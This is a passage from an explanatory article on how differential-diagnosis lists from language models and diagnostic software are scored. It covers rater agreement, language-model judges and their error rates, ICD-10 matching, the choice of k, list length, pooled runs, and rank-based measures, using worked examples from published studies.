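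Many studies make this decision in a single step, without recording how close each match was. *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists*, which tested Google's Gemini and Bard chatbots on published case reports, gave 1 point if an entry was the final diagnosis or "sufficiently close" to it. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Diagnostic Accuracy* went further and defined a close match as one that was clinically relevant and could lead to appropriate treatment. These rules are reasonable, but readers can't tell how many hits were exact.

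Two measures of the same thing can also disagree within one study. McDuff and colleagues report that 54% of AMIE's lists received a Bond score of 5, meaning that the correct diagnosis was present, but they report a top-10 accuracy of 59%, a difference of about 14 of 302 cases. The two figures should be nearly identical. Specialists assigned the Bond scores and also marked the position of any match, but one passage describes a language model marking the hits for top-k accuracy, which may explain the gap.

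### How often physicians agree

If two physicians score the same lists independently, the share on which they agree indicates how much the result depends on who did the scoring. Two physicians who call most lists hits will often agree by luck, however, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

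If two physicians each count 78 of 100 lists as hits and agree on 84, their expected agreement by chance is 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.53, which means their agreement beyond chance was roughly half of the maximum possible.

For a scale with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts less than one between 0 and 5. Brodeur and colleagues used linear weights.

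| What two physicians scored | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's lists, 70 conferences | 46 of 70 (66%) | 0.57 |
| o1-preview's lists, 143 conferences | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 |
| Lists for emergency patients | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 |
| o1-preview's test plans, conferences | 113 of 130 (87%) | 0.26 |

The kappa of 0.57 for GPT-4 is probably weighted too, although Kanjee and colleagues do not say so. The final score was 5 for 64% of the lists. If each rater gave a 5 that often, they would agree by chance on at least 41% of the lists (0.64²), and an observed agreement of 66% would then give an unweighted kappa of at most about 0.42.

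The last row shows why evaluators should report both percent agreement and kappa. The physicians agreed on 87% of the test plans, but kappa is low because nearly all the plans got the top mark, so chance alone would have produced high agreement. Kappa will fall for the same reason on lists of diagnoses as diagnostic systems improve.

Agreement was higher for o1-preview's lists than for GPT-4's, possibly because more of them contained the exact diagnosis, which is easy to recognize. Agreement was low for emergency patients, probably because their final diagnoses were less certain. The wording of the lists could also matter, because physicians wrote some of them and models wrote others.

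These agreement figures are for the full scale. Top-k accuracy does not depend on whether a list scores 2 or 3, so agreement on hits and misses is probably higher, but none of these studies reports that figure, which is the one a reader needs. Kanjee and colleagues had a third physician settle the 24 lists on which the first two differed, while Brodeur and colleagues settled their differences by discussion. Both methods give each list a single score, but the published accuracy then does not reflect the disagreement, and its confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling cases.

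Knowing which system wrote a list can also influence a rater, so Brodeur and colleagues hid the source of the lists for the emergency patients. They extracted the diagnoses from each answer, had a language model spell out abbreviations, such as "PE" for pulmonary embolism, and kept the top five. In a check of 100 pairs of original and rewritten lists, the meaning was the same in 99, and in the other the diagnoses had become a list of follow-up tests. When the two raters guessed whether a list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

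### Language models as judges

Having physicians score thousands of lists is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a language model instead. McDuff and colleagues used Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine. A short script split each list into separate diagnoses and removed the numbering. Med-PaLM 2 then received one diagnosis at a time, along with the case's final diagnosis and the question "Is our predicted diagnosis correct (y/n)?" A case counted as a hit at k if Med-PaLM 2 answered "y" for any of the first k diagnoses.

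The judge model is given only the two diagnosis names, with no case text, no definition of "correct" and no instructions on how to treat umbrella terms or wrong organisms. The matching rule therefore depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, and changing either can change the rule without anybody noticing.

McDuff and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on individual entries and found a kappa of 0.631. They also found that its accuracy curves were broadly similar to the human ones across all values of k. Similar curves are weaker evidence than they look, because a judge can be wrong about many individual cases and still produce nearly the right total if it wrongly accepts about as many lists as it wrongly rejects.

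CPC-Bench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its judge. The model looks for the final diagnosis in a list of ten and reports its rank. To validate it, Buckley and colleagues ran it on 1,467 lists that three physicians had scored in earlier studies. It agreed with the physicians on 86% of the lists (its accuracy), and its F1 score was 89%. F1 combines the share of the judge's hits that the physicians also scored as hits with the share of the physicians' hits that the judge found.

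This is a large validation set by the standards of the field. Together, the accuracy of 86% and F1 of 89% imply that the judge correctly accepted about 57% of the lists, correctly rejected about 29% and made errors on the other 14%. These two metrics don't distinguish false matches from missed matches, so the errors could be nearly all one kind or any mixture.

The split matters because the two kinds of error affect the score differently. Sensitivity is the share of true hits that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of true misses that it rejects. The figures for GPT-4.1 are compatible with a sensitivity from about 0.80 to 1 and a specificity from about 0.68 to 1. If physicians had counted 60% of the lists as hits, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would fit the figures well.

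### How the judge's errors change a score

Let p be the true share of hits, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge accepts a share s of the true hits. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − c of the misses, which make up 1 − p of the cases. The measured score m is the sum of the two:

$$m = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the cases a system got right (s = 0.9) and rejects 80% of the cases it got wrong (c = 0.8). A system with a true score of 70% then gets a measured score of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 69%, and one with a true score of 85% gets 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 79.5%. The 15-point gap between them shrinks to 10.5 points, because the judge's errors multiply every gap between two systems by s + c − 1, which is 0.7 here. A perfect system would get a measured score of only 90%.

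An evaluator who knows s and c can solve the equation for the true score:

$$p = \frac{m - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}$$

In CPC-Bench, o3 had a top-10 accuracy of 84%. If s = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the true figure would be about 91%. If all of the judge's errors were false matches, so that s = 1 and c = 0.68, it would be about 76%. These figures are illustrations rather than corrected scores, because GPT-4.1 may not make the same errors on o3's lists as on the validation lists. But they show that a judge with 86% accuracy leaves an uncertainty much larger than the confidence interval from 377 cases, which is about 4 points either way.

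The formula assumes that the judge treats every system alike. If one system writes precise names and another writes long entries that mention several diseases, a lenient judge may accept more of the second system's wrong answers. This could make equally accurate systems appear to differ, or make the less accurate system appear better. Mistakes in extracting diagnoses from CaBot's essays could also distort its score.

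Grading entries one by one brings another problem, because each wrong entry is a new chance for a false match. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share f of wrong entries and its mistakes are independent. A list of L wrong entries then becomes a false hit with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^L$$

A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect entries (f = 1%) gives false credit to 9.6% of ten-entry lists that lack the diagnosis, and to 22% of such lists with 25 entries. With ten entries, an f of about 2.2% is enough to lower list-level specificity to 0.8.

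A rate of that size is plausible. McDuff and colleagues' kappa of 0.631 applies to single entries, perhaps 6% of which were true matches. If the judge and the specialists accepted about the same number of entries, they disagreed on roughly 4% of all entries, and only the judge accepted about half of those. That gives a false-match rate of about 2%. The estimate is rough, and the effect on whole lists is probably smaller than the formula predicts, because false matches tend to cluster. A judge that accepts one near-synonym is likely to accept the next.

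The inflation grows with k, since the judge checks one entry for top-1 accuracy and ten for top-10. Part of the published rise from top-1 to top-10 may therefore come from the judge's errors. Showing the judge the whole list at once, as in CPC-Bench, avoids this simple accumulation, but a longer list still contains more near misses that the judge could mistake for the answer.

The best protection is to have physicians score a sample of the lists under test, without knowing which system wrote them, and to report sensitivity and specificity for each system. Specificity is hard to estimate for good systems because they produce few misses. For example, o1-preview missed the exact diagnosis in only 31 of 143 cases, and a specificity of 80% estimated from 30 misses has a 95% confidence interval about 30 points wide. The evaluator may have to score a larger share of the misses than of the hits to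 get a useful estimate.

### Matching through disease codes

Another approach is to translate every diagnosis into a standard code and compare the codes. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which arranges them in a tree with four levels. For example, the chapter for respiratory diseases (J00–J99) contains a section for influenza and pneumonia (J09–J18), which contains a category for influenza from an unidentified virus (J11), which contains subcategories such as J11.1.

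To translate a diagnosis into an ICD-10 code, an embedding model first finds the 15 ICD-10 names nearest to it. The model turns text into lists of numbers so that similar phrases are close together. GPT-4o then picks one of the 15 names. Lim and colleagues tested this on 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand. The nearest name alone was right 71.3% of the time, and GPT-4o's choice was right 93.1% of the time. The correct code was among the 15 candidates for 99% of the diagnoses, so most of GPT-4o's errors happened when the correct code was available.

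The main benefit of using one table of codes is consistency. Lim and colleagues ran 22 language models on 730 synthetic patients and collected 80,300 diagnoses, which contained only 4,905 different phrases. They coded each phrase once and applied the same table to every model, so a phrase gets the same code no matter which model wrote it, and anyone with the table can check a disputed match. A language model still makes the difficult choice of code, but only once per phrase, and people can inspect and correct it.

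The tree also lets evaluators give partial credit by a fixed rule. If a patient has influenza, a diagnosis of viral upper airway infection falls in the right chapter, but migraine does not. Evaluators can report how often a system found the right chapter, section, category or subcategory, whereas a Bond score requires a physician to judge how close the answer was.

Three of the seven coding errors that Lim and colleagues list were wrong even at the next level up in the tree, although they write that every error was correct there. Two of them gave drug-induced acute kidney injury a code from a different section of the kidney chapter. In the third, the pipeline coded "transient fatigue" as heat fatigue, which is in a different chapter. The other four errors fall in the right three-character category, so comparing at that level would raise the accuracy to 98 of 101, or 97%. However, different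 diseases in the same category would then count as the same.

A match requires both the listed diagnosis and the final diagnosis to get the right code. If each is coded correctly 93.1% of the time and the errors are independent, two names for the same disease would both get the correct code only about 87% of the time. An evaluator might expect a language-model judge to be at least as sensitive.

Rare diseases are likely to be a bigger obstacle on conference cases. Lim and colleagues' synthetic patients have only 49 conditions, most of them common, while NEJM conferences favour diseases that are rare or take an unusual form. ICD-10 has no separate code for anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis, so a system that listed plain "dermatomyositis" would get full credit if diagnoses were compared by code. *Listeria* myocarditis has the opposite problem, because ICD-10 has one code for the infection and another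 for the inflamed heart muscle, and the pipeline has to pick one.

Distance in the tree is also a poor guide to how similar two diseases are clinically. Pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung cancer and pulmonary embolism can all cause a cough and an abnormal chest scan, but ICD-10 puts them in four different chapters. Conversely, GPT-4's list for the patient with anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis scored 0 on the Bond scale because the physicians saw nothing on it close to the answer. ICD-10 puts lupus, Behçet disease and mixed connective tissue disease in the same section as dermatomyositis, so a tree-based score would give that list substantial credit. Lim and colleagues use the codes to score whole lists, and their measure can rank a list that lacks the final diagnosis above one that includes it.

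## Choosing k and handling lists of different lengths

After a judge marks the entry that matches the final diagnosis, the evaluator has to choose k. A larger k never lowers a system's score, but it can raise one system's score much more than another's, so the choice of k can determine which system scores higher.

The evaluator sets k, but the system, or the prompt it receives, sets how many diagnoses the list contains. Suppose a system would have named the final diagnosis for case i at position r*_i if it had gone on listing diseases indefinitely, but it stopped after L_i entries. The case is a hit when

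$$r^*_i \le \min(k, L_i)$$

where min is the smaller of the two numbers. If the diagnosis would have come seventh, a system that stops after six entries misses it even at k = 10, while a system that writes ten entries gets a hit. Once k exceeds the length of the list, raising it further changes nothing. A system that always returns five diagnoses has the same top-5, top-10 and top-25 accuracy.

Some evaluators let the system choose the length of its list. Tenner, Cottone and Chavez (2024), in *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions*, gave ChatGPT-3.5, then the free version, 40 conferences from 2022 and asked for a differential diagnosis without specifying a number. The lists had between 3 and 12 entries, with an average of 7, and their length seemed random. The final diagnosis appeared in 17 of the 40 lists (42.5%). This figure is neither top-7 nor top-10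 accuracy, because ChatGPT-3.5 made up to four times as many guesses for some patients as for others.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how many diagnoses a model lists. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on emergency department records, where the correct answers are the diagnoses that the hospital recorded for the visit. It ran two models with a plain prompt and again with five examples of short answers. The examples cut the average list from 3.43 entries to 2.21 for GPT-5.5 and from 5.78 to 2.76 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The models' medical knowledge hadn't changed, but with shorter lists their recall of the diagnoses that the record clearly supported fell from 77% to 59% for GPT-5.5 and from 83% to 68% for Claude.

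### How the choice of k can reverse a ranking

In an invented test with 20 cases, System A returns ten diagnoses per case. It puts the final diagnosis first in nine cases, second in two and fourth in one, and leaves it out in the other eight. System B returns 25 diagnoses per case. It puts the final diagnosis first in six cases, third in three, seventh in three and fourteenth in two, and leaves it out in the other six.

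| k | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) | A |
| 3 | 11 (55%) | 9 (45%) | A |
| 5 | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) | A |
| 10 | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) | tie |
| 25 | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) | B |

System A has higher top-k accuracy than system B for every k up to 6, the two tie from 7 to 13, and B is higher from 14 onward. Top-10 accuracy alone would make them look equally good, but a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis would get the right disease 1.5 times as often from A as from B.

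B's lead at k = 25 also depends on list length. A stopped after ten entries, so the test compares ten guesses with 25. If A had continued, it might have found some of its eight missing diagnoses too. B's longer lists contain the answer more often, but we can't tell from the table whether B would still be ahead if both systems had written 25 entries.

### The same reversal on 201 real cases

Bridges (2024), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, compared the diagnosis generator Isabel Pro with ChatGPT-4 on 201 cases: 165 from the NEJM and the 36 unpublished cases also used to test DXplain. Bridges looked much further down the lists than most evaluators do, and told ChatGPT-4 to give at least 40 diagnoses in order of likelihood.

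Both systems received the same patient age, sex, travel history and list of findings, rather than the full text of the case. In a case from a 2008 conference, a 63-year-old man's findings included a kidney mass and lung nodules, and both systems ranked renal cell carcinoma first. If a system did not list the correct diagnosis, Bridges recorded the rank as 50, which does not affect top-k accuracy for any k up to 40.

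| First k entries | Isabel Pro | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 69% |
| 20 | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 87% | 82% |

ChatGPT-4 also led at k = 1 and k = 5, and Isabel Pro also led at k = 30, so the curves cross somewhere between 10 and 20. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same cases, gives the top-10 accuracies more exactly as 0.650 for Isabel Pro and 0.687 for ChatGPT-4. Over the whole list, Isabel Pro included the diagnosis in 175 cases and ChatGPT-4 in 164. (The 2024 abstract gives 165 for ChatGPT-4, which also fits the paper's list of 36 missed diagnoses.) ChatGPT-4 was about seven cases ahead at k = 10 and about eleven behind at full length. Both leads are small enough that another 201 cases might reverse either one.

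The crossing probably reflects how the two programs build their lists. Isabel Pro orders diseases by how often the patient's symptoms appear with each one in its reference texts, which produces a broad, roughly ordered list. ChatGPT-4 put the right disease near the top more often but ran out of good candidates sooner. It wrote roughly ten diagnoses at a time, so getting a long list required repeated requests and could take ten minutes or longer, while Isabel Pro's list usually appeared at once.

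Reordering a list can improve accuracy at a small k, but it can't add a missing diagnosis. In the follow-up, Bridges and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 Isabel Pro's full list for each case and asked it to rerank the entries without adding any. Top-10 accuracy rose from 0.650 to 0.720, a gain of about 14 cases. But they also report that the number of cases with the correct diagnosis anywhere in the list rose from 175 to 186, which is impossible if ChatGPT-4 only changed the order. It may have added diagnoses despite the instruction, or the matching may have been looser in that run. Some of the gain at k = 10 may therefore not come from better ranking.

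*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports a milder reversal. On the 70 conferences that Kanjee and colleagues had used, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than Google's AMIE at k = 1, though the difference was not statistically significant. AMIE was more accurate at every larger k, and the gap was widest above k = 2. McDuff and colleagues found similar trends with each of the three language models they used as the judge.

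### What extra entries are worth

Bridges argues that the usual limit of ten diagnoses is arbitrary and hinders diagnosis, and that a list of 40 is 33% more accurate. That figure is right for Isabel Pro, whose accuracy rose from 65% to 87%, but ChatGPT-4 improved by about 19%.

Each extra hit takes more reading. Isabel Pro listed the diagnosis in its first ten entries in 65% of cases, or about one hit for every 15 entries. Entries 11 to 40 contained it in a further 22% of cases, or about one hit for every 136 entries. Nobody in the study had to read the lists, so its results can't show whether a doctor would recognize the right disease at position 33 among 39 wrong ones. Bridges thinks experienced physicians are good at ruling out many alternatives, which may be right.

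A longer list produces more hits only if the added diagnoses fit the patient. In *EarlyDx*, Li and colleagues included a baseline that gave every patient the three most common diagnoses in the training data, and it found only 8% of the diagnoses that the record clearly supported. Listing common diagnoses should do even worse on NEJM conferences, which seldom repeat a disease. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* compared two OpenAI models on 75 Massachusetts General Hospital cases. GPT-3.5 gave an average of 30 different diagnoses per case over four runs and included the right one in 48% of cases, while GPT-4 gave about 15 and included it in 68%.

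Two tests of GPT-4 on the same 36 unpublished cases seem to show that a longer list adds almost nothing. Rutledge, in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPT-4 on common clinical scenarios and challenging cases*, asked for the most likely diagnosis and all other likely ones, and found the correct diagnosis among the first six entries in 22 cases (61%). Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, asked for at least 25 diagnoses and found the correct one among the first 25 in 23 cases (64%). They considered the two results consistent and attributed part of the small difference to their longer list.

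The two results agree much less than the totals suggest. In the study by Feldman and colleagues, only 13 of GPT-4's 23 hits were in the first five entries, and the study's scoring lets us calculate the maximum number ranked 6 to 10. A diagnosis ranked 1 to 5 earned 5 points, one ranked 6 to 10 earned 4, and so on down to 1 point for ranks 21 to 25. GPT-4 earned 91 points, 65 of them from the 13 hits in the first five entries, so the other ten hits earned 26. If six of those ten had been ranked 6 to 10, they would have earned 24 points and the remaining four at least 4 more, for a total of at least 28. At most five can therefore have been ranked 6 to 10, so GPT-4's top-10 accuracy was at most 18 of 36, or 50%, whereas Rutledge reported 61% within six entries.

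Several differences between the tests probably explain these results. A model asked for 25 diagnoses may spread its suggestions across many possibilities, so that the best ones come later. Feldman and colleagues also asked for answers that were as specific as possible, and they checked matches against a list of acceptable synonyms from the people who wrote the cases. Rutledge may have accepted looser matches. The tests took place in January and March 2024, and GPT-4 doesn't give the same list every time. With only 36 cases, we can't tell how much each of these mattered. In the longer lists, GPT-4's entries after the sixth supplied between five and ten of the 23 hits, so the scores of 61% and 64% don't mean that those entries were nearly worthless.

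Shortening a list can also lose correct diagnoses. After ChatGPT-3.5 gave a differential diagnosis for each of the 40 conferences, Tenner and colleagues asked it to narrow each list to the most likely diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was on the original list in 17 cases (42.5%), but the model chose it in 11 (27.5%). The lower figure resembles top-1 accuracy, but it comes from a second question, in which the model could choose a disease that it had not listed first.

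### Cutting the model's list to the physician's length

Differences in list length matter most when a system is compared with people. McDuff and colleagues asked physicians for three to ten diagnoses but prompted AMIE for at least ten. Unassisted physicians gave a median of six (interquartile range five to nine). AMIE therefore had about four more guesses in a typical case at k = 10, which could explain part of its lead in top-10 accuracy, 59.1% to 33.6%.

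To test whether AMIE's list of ten diagnoses gave it an advantage over physicians, McDuff and colleagues cut its list for each case to the number of diagnoses the physician had given. AMIE's accuracy was then 59.4%, and they concluded that the full list had given it no advantage.

The result is odd, because cutting a list can remove hits but never add them. If the lists and the judge's decisions had been the same, it could not have been higher than 59.1%. The difference is only about one case in 302, and it may come from a separate run or round of judging.

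It is more puzzling that the cut lowered AMIE's accuracy so little. McDuff and colleagues describe the resulting 59.4% as similar to AMIE's accuracy at k = 9 and k = 10. At least half of the physicians' lists had six entries or fewer, so in those cases the cut should have removed every hit that AMIE had at ranks 7 to 10. Physicians probably write short lists when they recognize the illness, and AMIE probably ranks the diagnosis high in the same cases. This could explain the small loss, because the cut would then remove few correct diagnoses even when it removes many entries. If so, the control is more lenient to AMIE than a cut to six entries in every case.

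Comparing accuracy at k = 1 gives better evidence that AMIE's lead does not come only from longer lists, because each side gets one guess. AMIE was right in 29.2% of cases and the unassisted physicians in 15.9%. AMIE's first guess was right nearly as often as the physicians' full lists contained the diagnosis (33.6%).

Even with this control, the comparison at k = 10 may not have been fair, because the two sides had different instructions. AMIE's prompt asked it to cover many unique possibilities. A physician who stopped at six may have thought of a seventh disease but judged it too unlikely to pursue, which is sensible in a clinic but can lower the score on a test that doesn't penalize wrong entries. Cutting AMIE's list shows how AMIE does with the physician's number of guesses, but not how the physicians would have done with ten. Measuring that would require asking the physicians for exactly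 ten diagnoses, which would probably raise their score.

List length also complicates the comparison of physicians with and without help. Their lists averaged 6.4 entries when they worked alone, 6.9 after they used search engines and other references, and 7.6 after they used AMIE. The 0.7-entry gap between the two kinds of help is small, but it could explain some of the difference in top-10 accuracy (44.5% with search and 51.8% with AMIE).

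### Ways to set k

Most evaluators use the same k for every system, usually ten. A fixed k is easy to explain and lets readers compare systems. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical differential diagnosis as having five to ten candidates, which makes ten a natural upper limit. But a single k hides any crossing of the systems' accuracy curves, and it can be abused if the evaluator picks it after seeing the results. In the 20-case example, A's developer could truthfully report a 10-point lead at k = 3, and B's developer could do the same at k = 25. Evaluators should choose the main k before they run the test.

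A fixed k gives a fair comparison only if every system is allowed to list k diagnoses. Evaluators can give all systems an equal budget by cutting every list to its first k entries and reporting the result for several values of k, as Li and colleagues did in *EarlyDx*. Their own small model, trained on similar records, wrote only 1.2 diagnoses per patient on average, so its recall rose only from 51% at k = 1 to 54% at k = 5. Nemotron-550B, a much larger model from Nvidia, rose from about 41% to the same 54%. Reporting only k = 5 would have made the two models look equal.

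Li and colleagues write that the ranking "inverts" at k = 1, but their figures support this only in part. At k = 5, GPT-5.5 reached 77% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 81%. They report that the frontier models gained 16 to 20 points between k = 1 and k = 5. If that range includes these two, GPT-5.5 was at 57% or more at k = 1 and Claude at 61% or more, and both were still ahead of the small model's 51%. It would also mean that most of their correct answers were already in first place, although Li and colleagues conclude that these lay mainly in later positions. (A patient in this test can have several correct diagnoses, so even a perfect system would miss some at k = 1. Conference cases with one final diagnosis don't have this problem.)

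Counting the same number of entries from each system removes the advantage of longer lists, but the number requested in the prompt can still affect the results. The first five entries of a list of 25 may differ from the list the same model writes when asked for five, as the two GPT-4 tests on the 36 cases suggest. It is therefore better to ask each system for exactly the number of entries the test will count, and to cut lists only when a system ignores the request. Because cutting relies on the order of the list, the prompt should ask for the most likely diagnosis first.

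Publishing the whole curve of accuracy at every k, from 1 to the full length of the list, gives readers the most information. If one system's curve is above the other's throughout, no choice of k can reverse the result. If the curves cross, readers can see where. The comparison still needs lists of the same length, because the curve of a system that stops early is flat from that point on. The curve is also jagged when there are few cases. In the 20-case example, each case is worth five percentage points, so one different answer could move the crossing point by several places. Some evaluators reduce the curve to a single figure, such as the mean reciprocal rank, which gives more credit when the correct diagnosis is nearer the top of the list.

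Another approach is to choose k according to how people will use the list. Li and colleagues contrast a triage screen that displays one working diagnosis with a worksheet on which a doctor considers many. For the screen, k = 1 is the right test, and a system that usually ranks the correct diagnosis fifth is of little use. A worksheet can hold ten or more entries, and leaving the disease off the list is worse than ranking it low.

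Doctors' own lists vary too much in length to suggest a single k. The clinician who worked through emergency records for Li and colleagues listed 2.6 diagnoses per patient, and the physicians in the AMIE study typically listed six. The expert discussants of the 75 conferences in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* mentioned an average of nearly 17. The setting probably explains much of this difference. An emergency doctor has to act on the list within hours, while a discussant at a teaching conference is expected to explain why each disease does or doesn't fit.

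Some systems also grade their own suggestions, and an evaluator could use those grades to set the cutoff. Isabel labels each suggestion "more likely", "likely" or "less likely". *Cracking the code*, which compared Isabel with expert case conferences on rare diseases, found that it returned more than ten suggestions for every patient, so the evaluators separated the first ten from the rest. A median of four of those ten were labeled "more likely". Counting only the suggestions with that label would test the ones the program recommends most strongly, but their number would vary from case to case, and a program could improve its score by using the label more freely.

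For most tests on conference cases, a reasonable plan is to ask every system for exactly ten ranked diagnoses, choose one k in advance for the main comparison, and also publish the curve of top-k accuracy for k from 1 to 10. The evaluator should also report the average and range of the list lengths, since systems don't always follow the instruction.

### Counting a hit if any of several runs succeeds

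Running a system several times on each case and counting a hit if any run is correct gives it more guesses without making any list longer. Wu and colleagues did this in *MedCaseReasoning*, a benchmark they built from published case reports. They ran each model ten times per case, with the randomness of its output set fairly high, and reported 1-shot, 5-shot and 10-shot accuracy. A "shot" here is an attempt, rather than an example in the prompt as is usual in machine learning, so 10-shot accuracy is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts was correct. When they needed one of the ten answers to examine a model's reasoning, they used the "best-of-10" response, a randomly chosen correct answer if there was one.

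They also ran the models on 302 NEJM conferences.

| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.0% | 57.9% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27.2% | 40.7% | 43.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 14.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.0% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

Going from one attempt to ten adds 19 points to o3's score and triples the score of LLaMA, a small model from Meta. LLaMA and Qwen, a small model from Alibaba, are tied after one attempt, but LLaMA is nine points ahead after ten, probably because its answers vary more between attempts and so cover more diseases.

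If a model names the right disease with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − (1 − q)^N. A disease that the model names only one time in ten therefore has a 65% chance of counting as a hit over ten attempts. If o3 had the same 43% chance of being right on every conference, it would have named the right disease at least once in ten attempts on 99.6% of them. It did so on 62.3%, so o3 seems to be nearly always right on some cases and nearly always wrong on others.

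The number of attempts, like k, can change how models rank. Wu and colleagues report that MedReason-8B, a small medical model they had trained further on case reports, outperformed the much larger DeepSeek R1 on their own 897 test cases. MedReason-8B scored higher with ten attempts (50.1% to 48.0%), but DeepSeek R1 scored higher with one attempt (32.0% to 30.3%) and with five (44.7% to 43.0%).

A 10-shot score counts a case as a hit if any of ten runs gives the right diagnosis, whereas top-10 accuracy looks for the diagnosis in a single ranked list of ten. Suppose a patient has histoplasmosis, and in ten runs a model answers sarcoidosis five times, lymphoma three times, tuberculosis once and histoplasmosis once. The case is a hit under the 10-shot rule, but the model has suggested only four different diseases, and a doctor with the ten answers would have no reason to prefer the right one.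 The judge also gets ten chances to accept a wrong answer by mistake, as it does when it checks a list of ten entries one at a time.

Pooled runs can be compared with ordinary lists if the evaluator first combines them into a single ranked list. The simplest method is to rank the diagnoses by how many runs named them and then apply the usual top-k formula. In the example, sarcoidosis would rank first, lymphoma would rank second, and histoplasmosis and tuberculosis would tie for third. The case would be a miss at k = 1 and k = 2 and a hit at k = 4, and the result at k = 3 would depend on the rule for ties.

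Readers should check whether a study pools answers from several runs, even when it does not use the word "shot". In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, GPT-4's 15 diagnoses per case are the distinct ones from four runs. GPT-4 included the right disease in 68% of cases, but that figure probably refers to the combined list, which is longer than the list a doctor would get by asking once.

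## Measuring what a correct entry in the list leaves out

Top-10 accuracy gives the same score to a list that puts the final diagnosis first, followed by nine plausible alternatives, and a list that puts it tenth, below nine diseases that don't fit the patient. It also doesn't measure whether a list omits a disease that could kill the patient within hours. A list without the final diagnosis counts as a miss even if no doctor could have suspected that disease from the evidence then available.

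Evaluators have proposed measures for each of these gaps. Most require a reference beyond the final diagnosis, such as an expert's own list, and the same systems often rank differently depending on the measure used.

### Scores that depend on rank

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives each case 1 divided by the position of the final diagnosis, and 0 if the diagnosis is missing:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

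In the 20-case example, System A put the final diagnosis first nine times, second twice and fourth once, so its MRR is (9 + 2/2 + 1/4)/20 = 0.51. System B's is (6 + 3/3 + 3/7 + 2/14)/20 = 0.38. The two systems tied on top-10 accuracy, but A has the higher MRR because its correct entries were nearer the top. Unlike the mean rank, MRR covers every case, including the misses.

MRR is also a weighted average of the top-k accuracies:

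$$\text{MRR} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy}}{k(k+1)}$$

MRR puts half its weight on top-1 accuracy, a sixth on top-2, and about 9% on everything from k = 11 onward combined, so it mostly measures the first guess. In Kanjee and colleagues' evaluation, for example, GPT-4 ranked 27 of 70 final diagnoses first and 18 others slightly better than fifth on average. Its MRR must therefore lie between 0.44 and 0.51, whatever the exact ranks of those 18.

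Two very different systems can have the same MRR. A system that puts the diagnosis first in half the cases and omits it in the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that puts it second every time. A doctor who reads the whole list would be much better off with the system that always includes the diagnosis.

Feldman and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct diagnosis in the first five ranks, decreasing by band to 1 point for ranks 21 to 25. This scoring is equivalent to adding up the top-5, top-10, top-15, top-20 and top-25 accuracies. It reverses the order of the two example systems.

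| Measure, 20-case example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 45% | 30% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Rank-band points, out of 100 | 60 | 63 |

First and fifth place earn the same band score, so A gets no credit for its better first guesses. A diagnosis in fourteenth place earns three-fifths of full credit under the band score but only one-fourteenth under MRR. B also gains from listing 25 diagnoses while A lists ten. The choice between the two scores therefore depends on how far down the list the evaluator expects a doctor to read.

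### Precision and F1

To count the wrong entries, an evaluator can borrow two more measures from information retrieval. If a list has L entries, the reference answer has Y diagnoses, and m of them match, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{L}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{Y}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{L+Y}$$

Precision is the share of listed diagnoses that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

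Precision and F1 don't work well on a case with one final diagnosis. A ten-entry list can have at most one match, so its precision is at most 10% and its F1 at most 0.18, however sensible the other nine entries are. In the 20-case example, A's precision is 6% and B's is under 3%, mostly because B's lists are longer.

The measures are more informative when each patient has several correct diagnoses, as in *EarlyDx*, the test on emergency records. Li and colleagues report these figures for the diagnoses that the record clearly supported:

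| | Average list length | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.8 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
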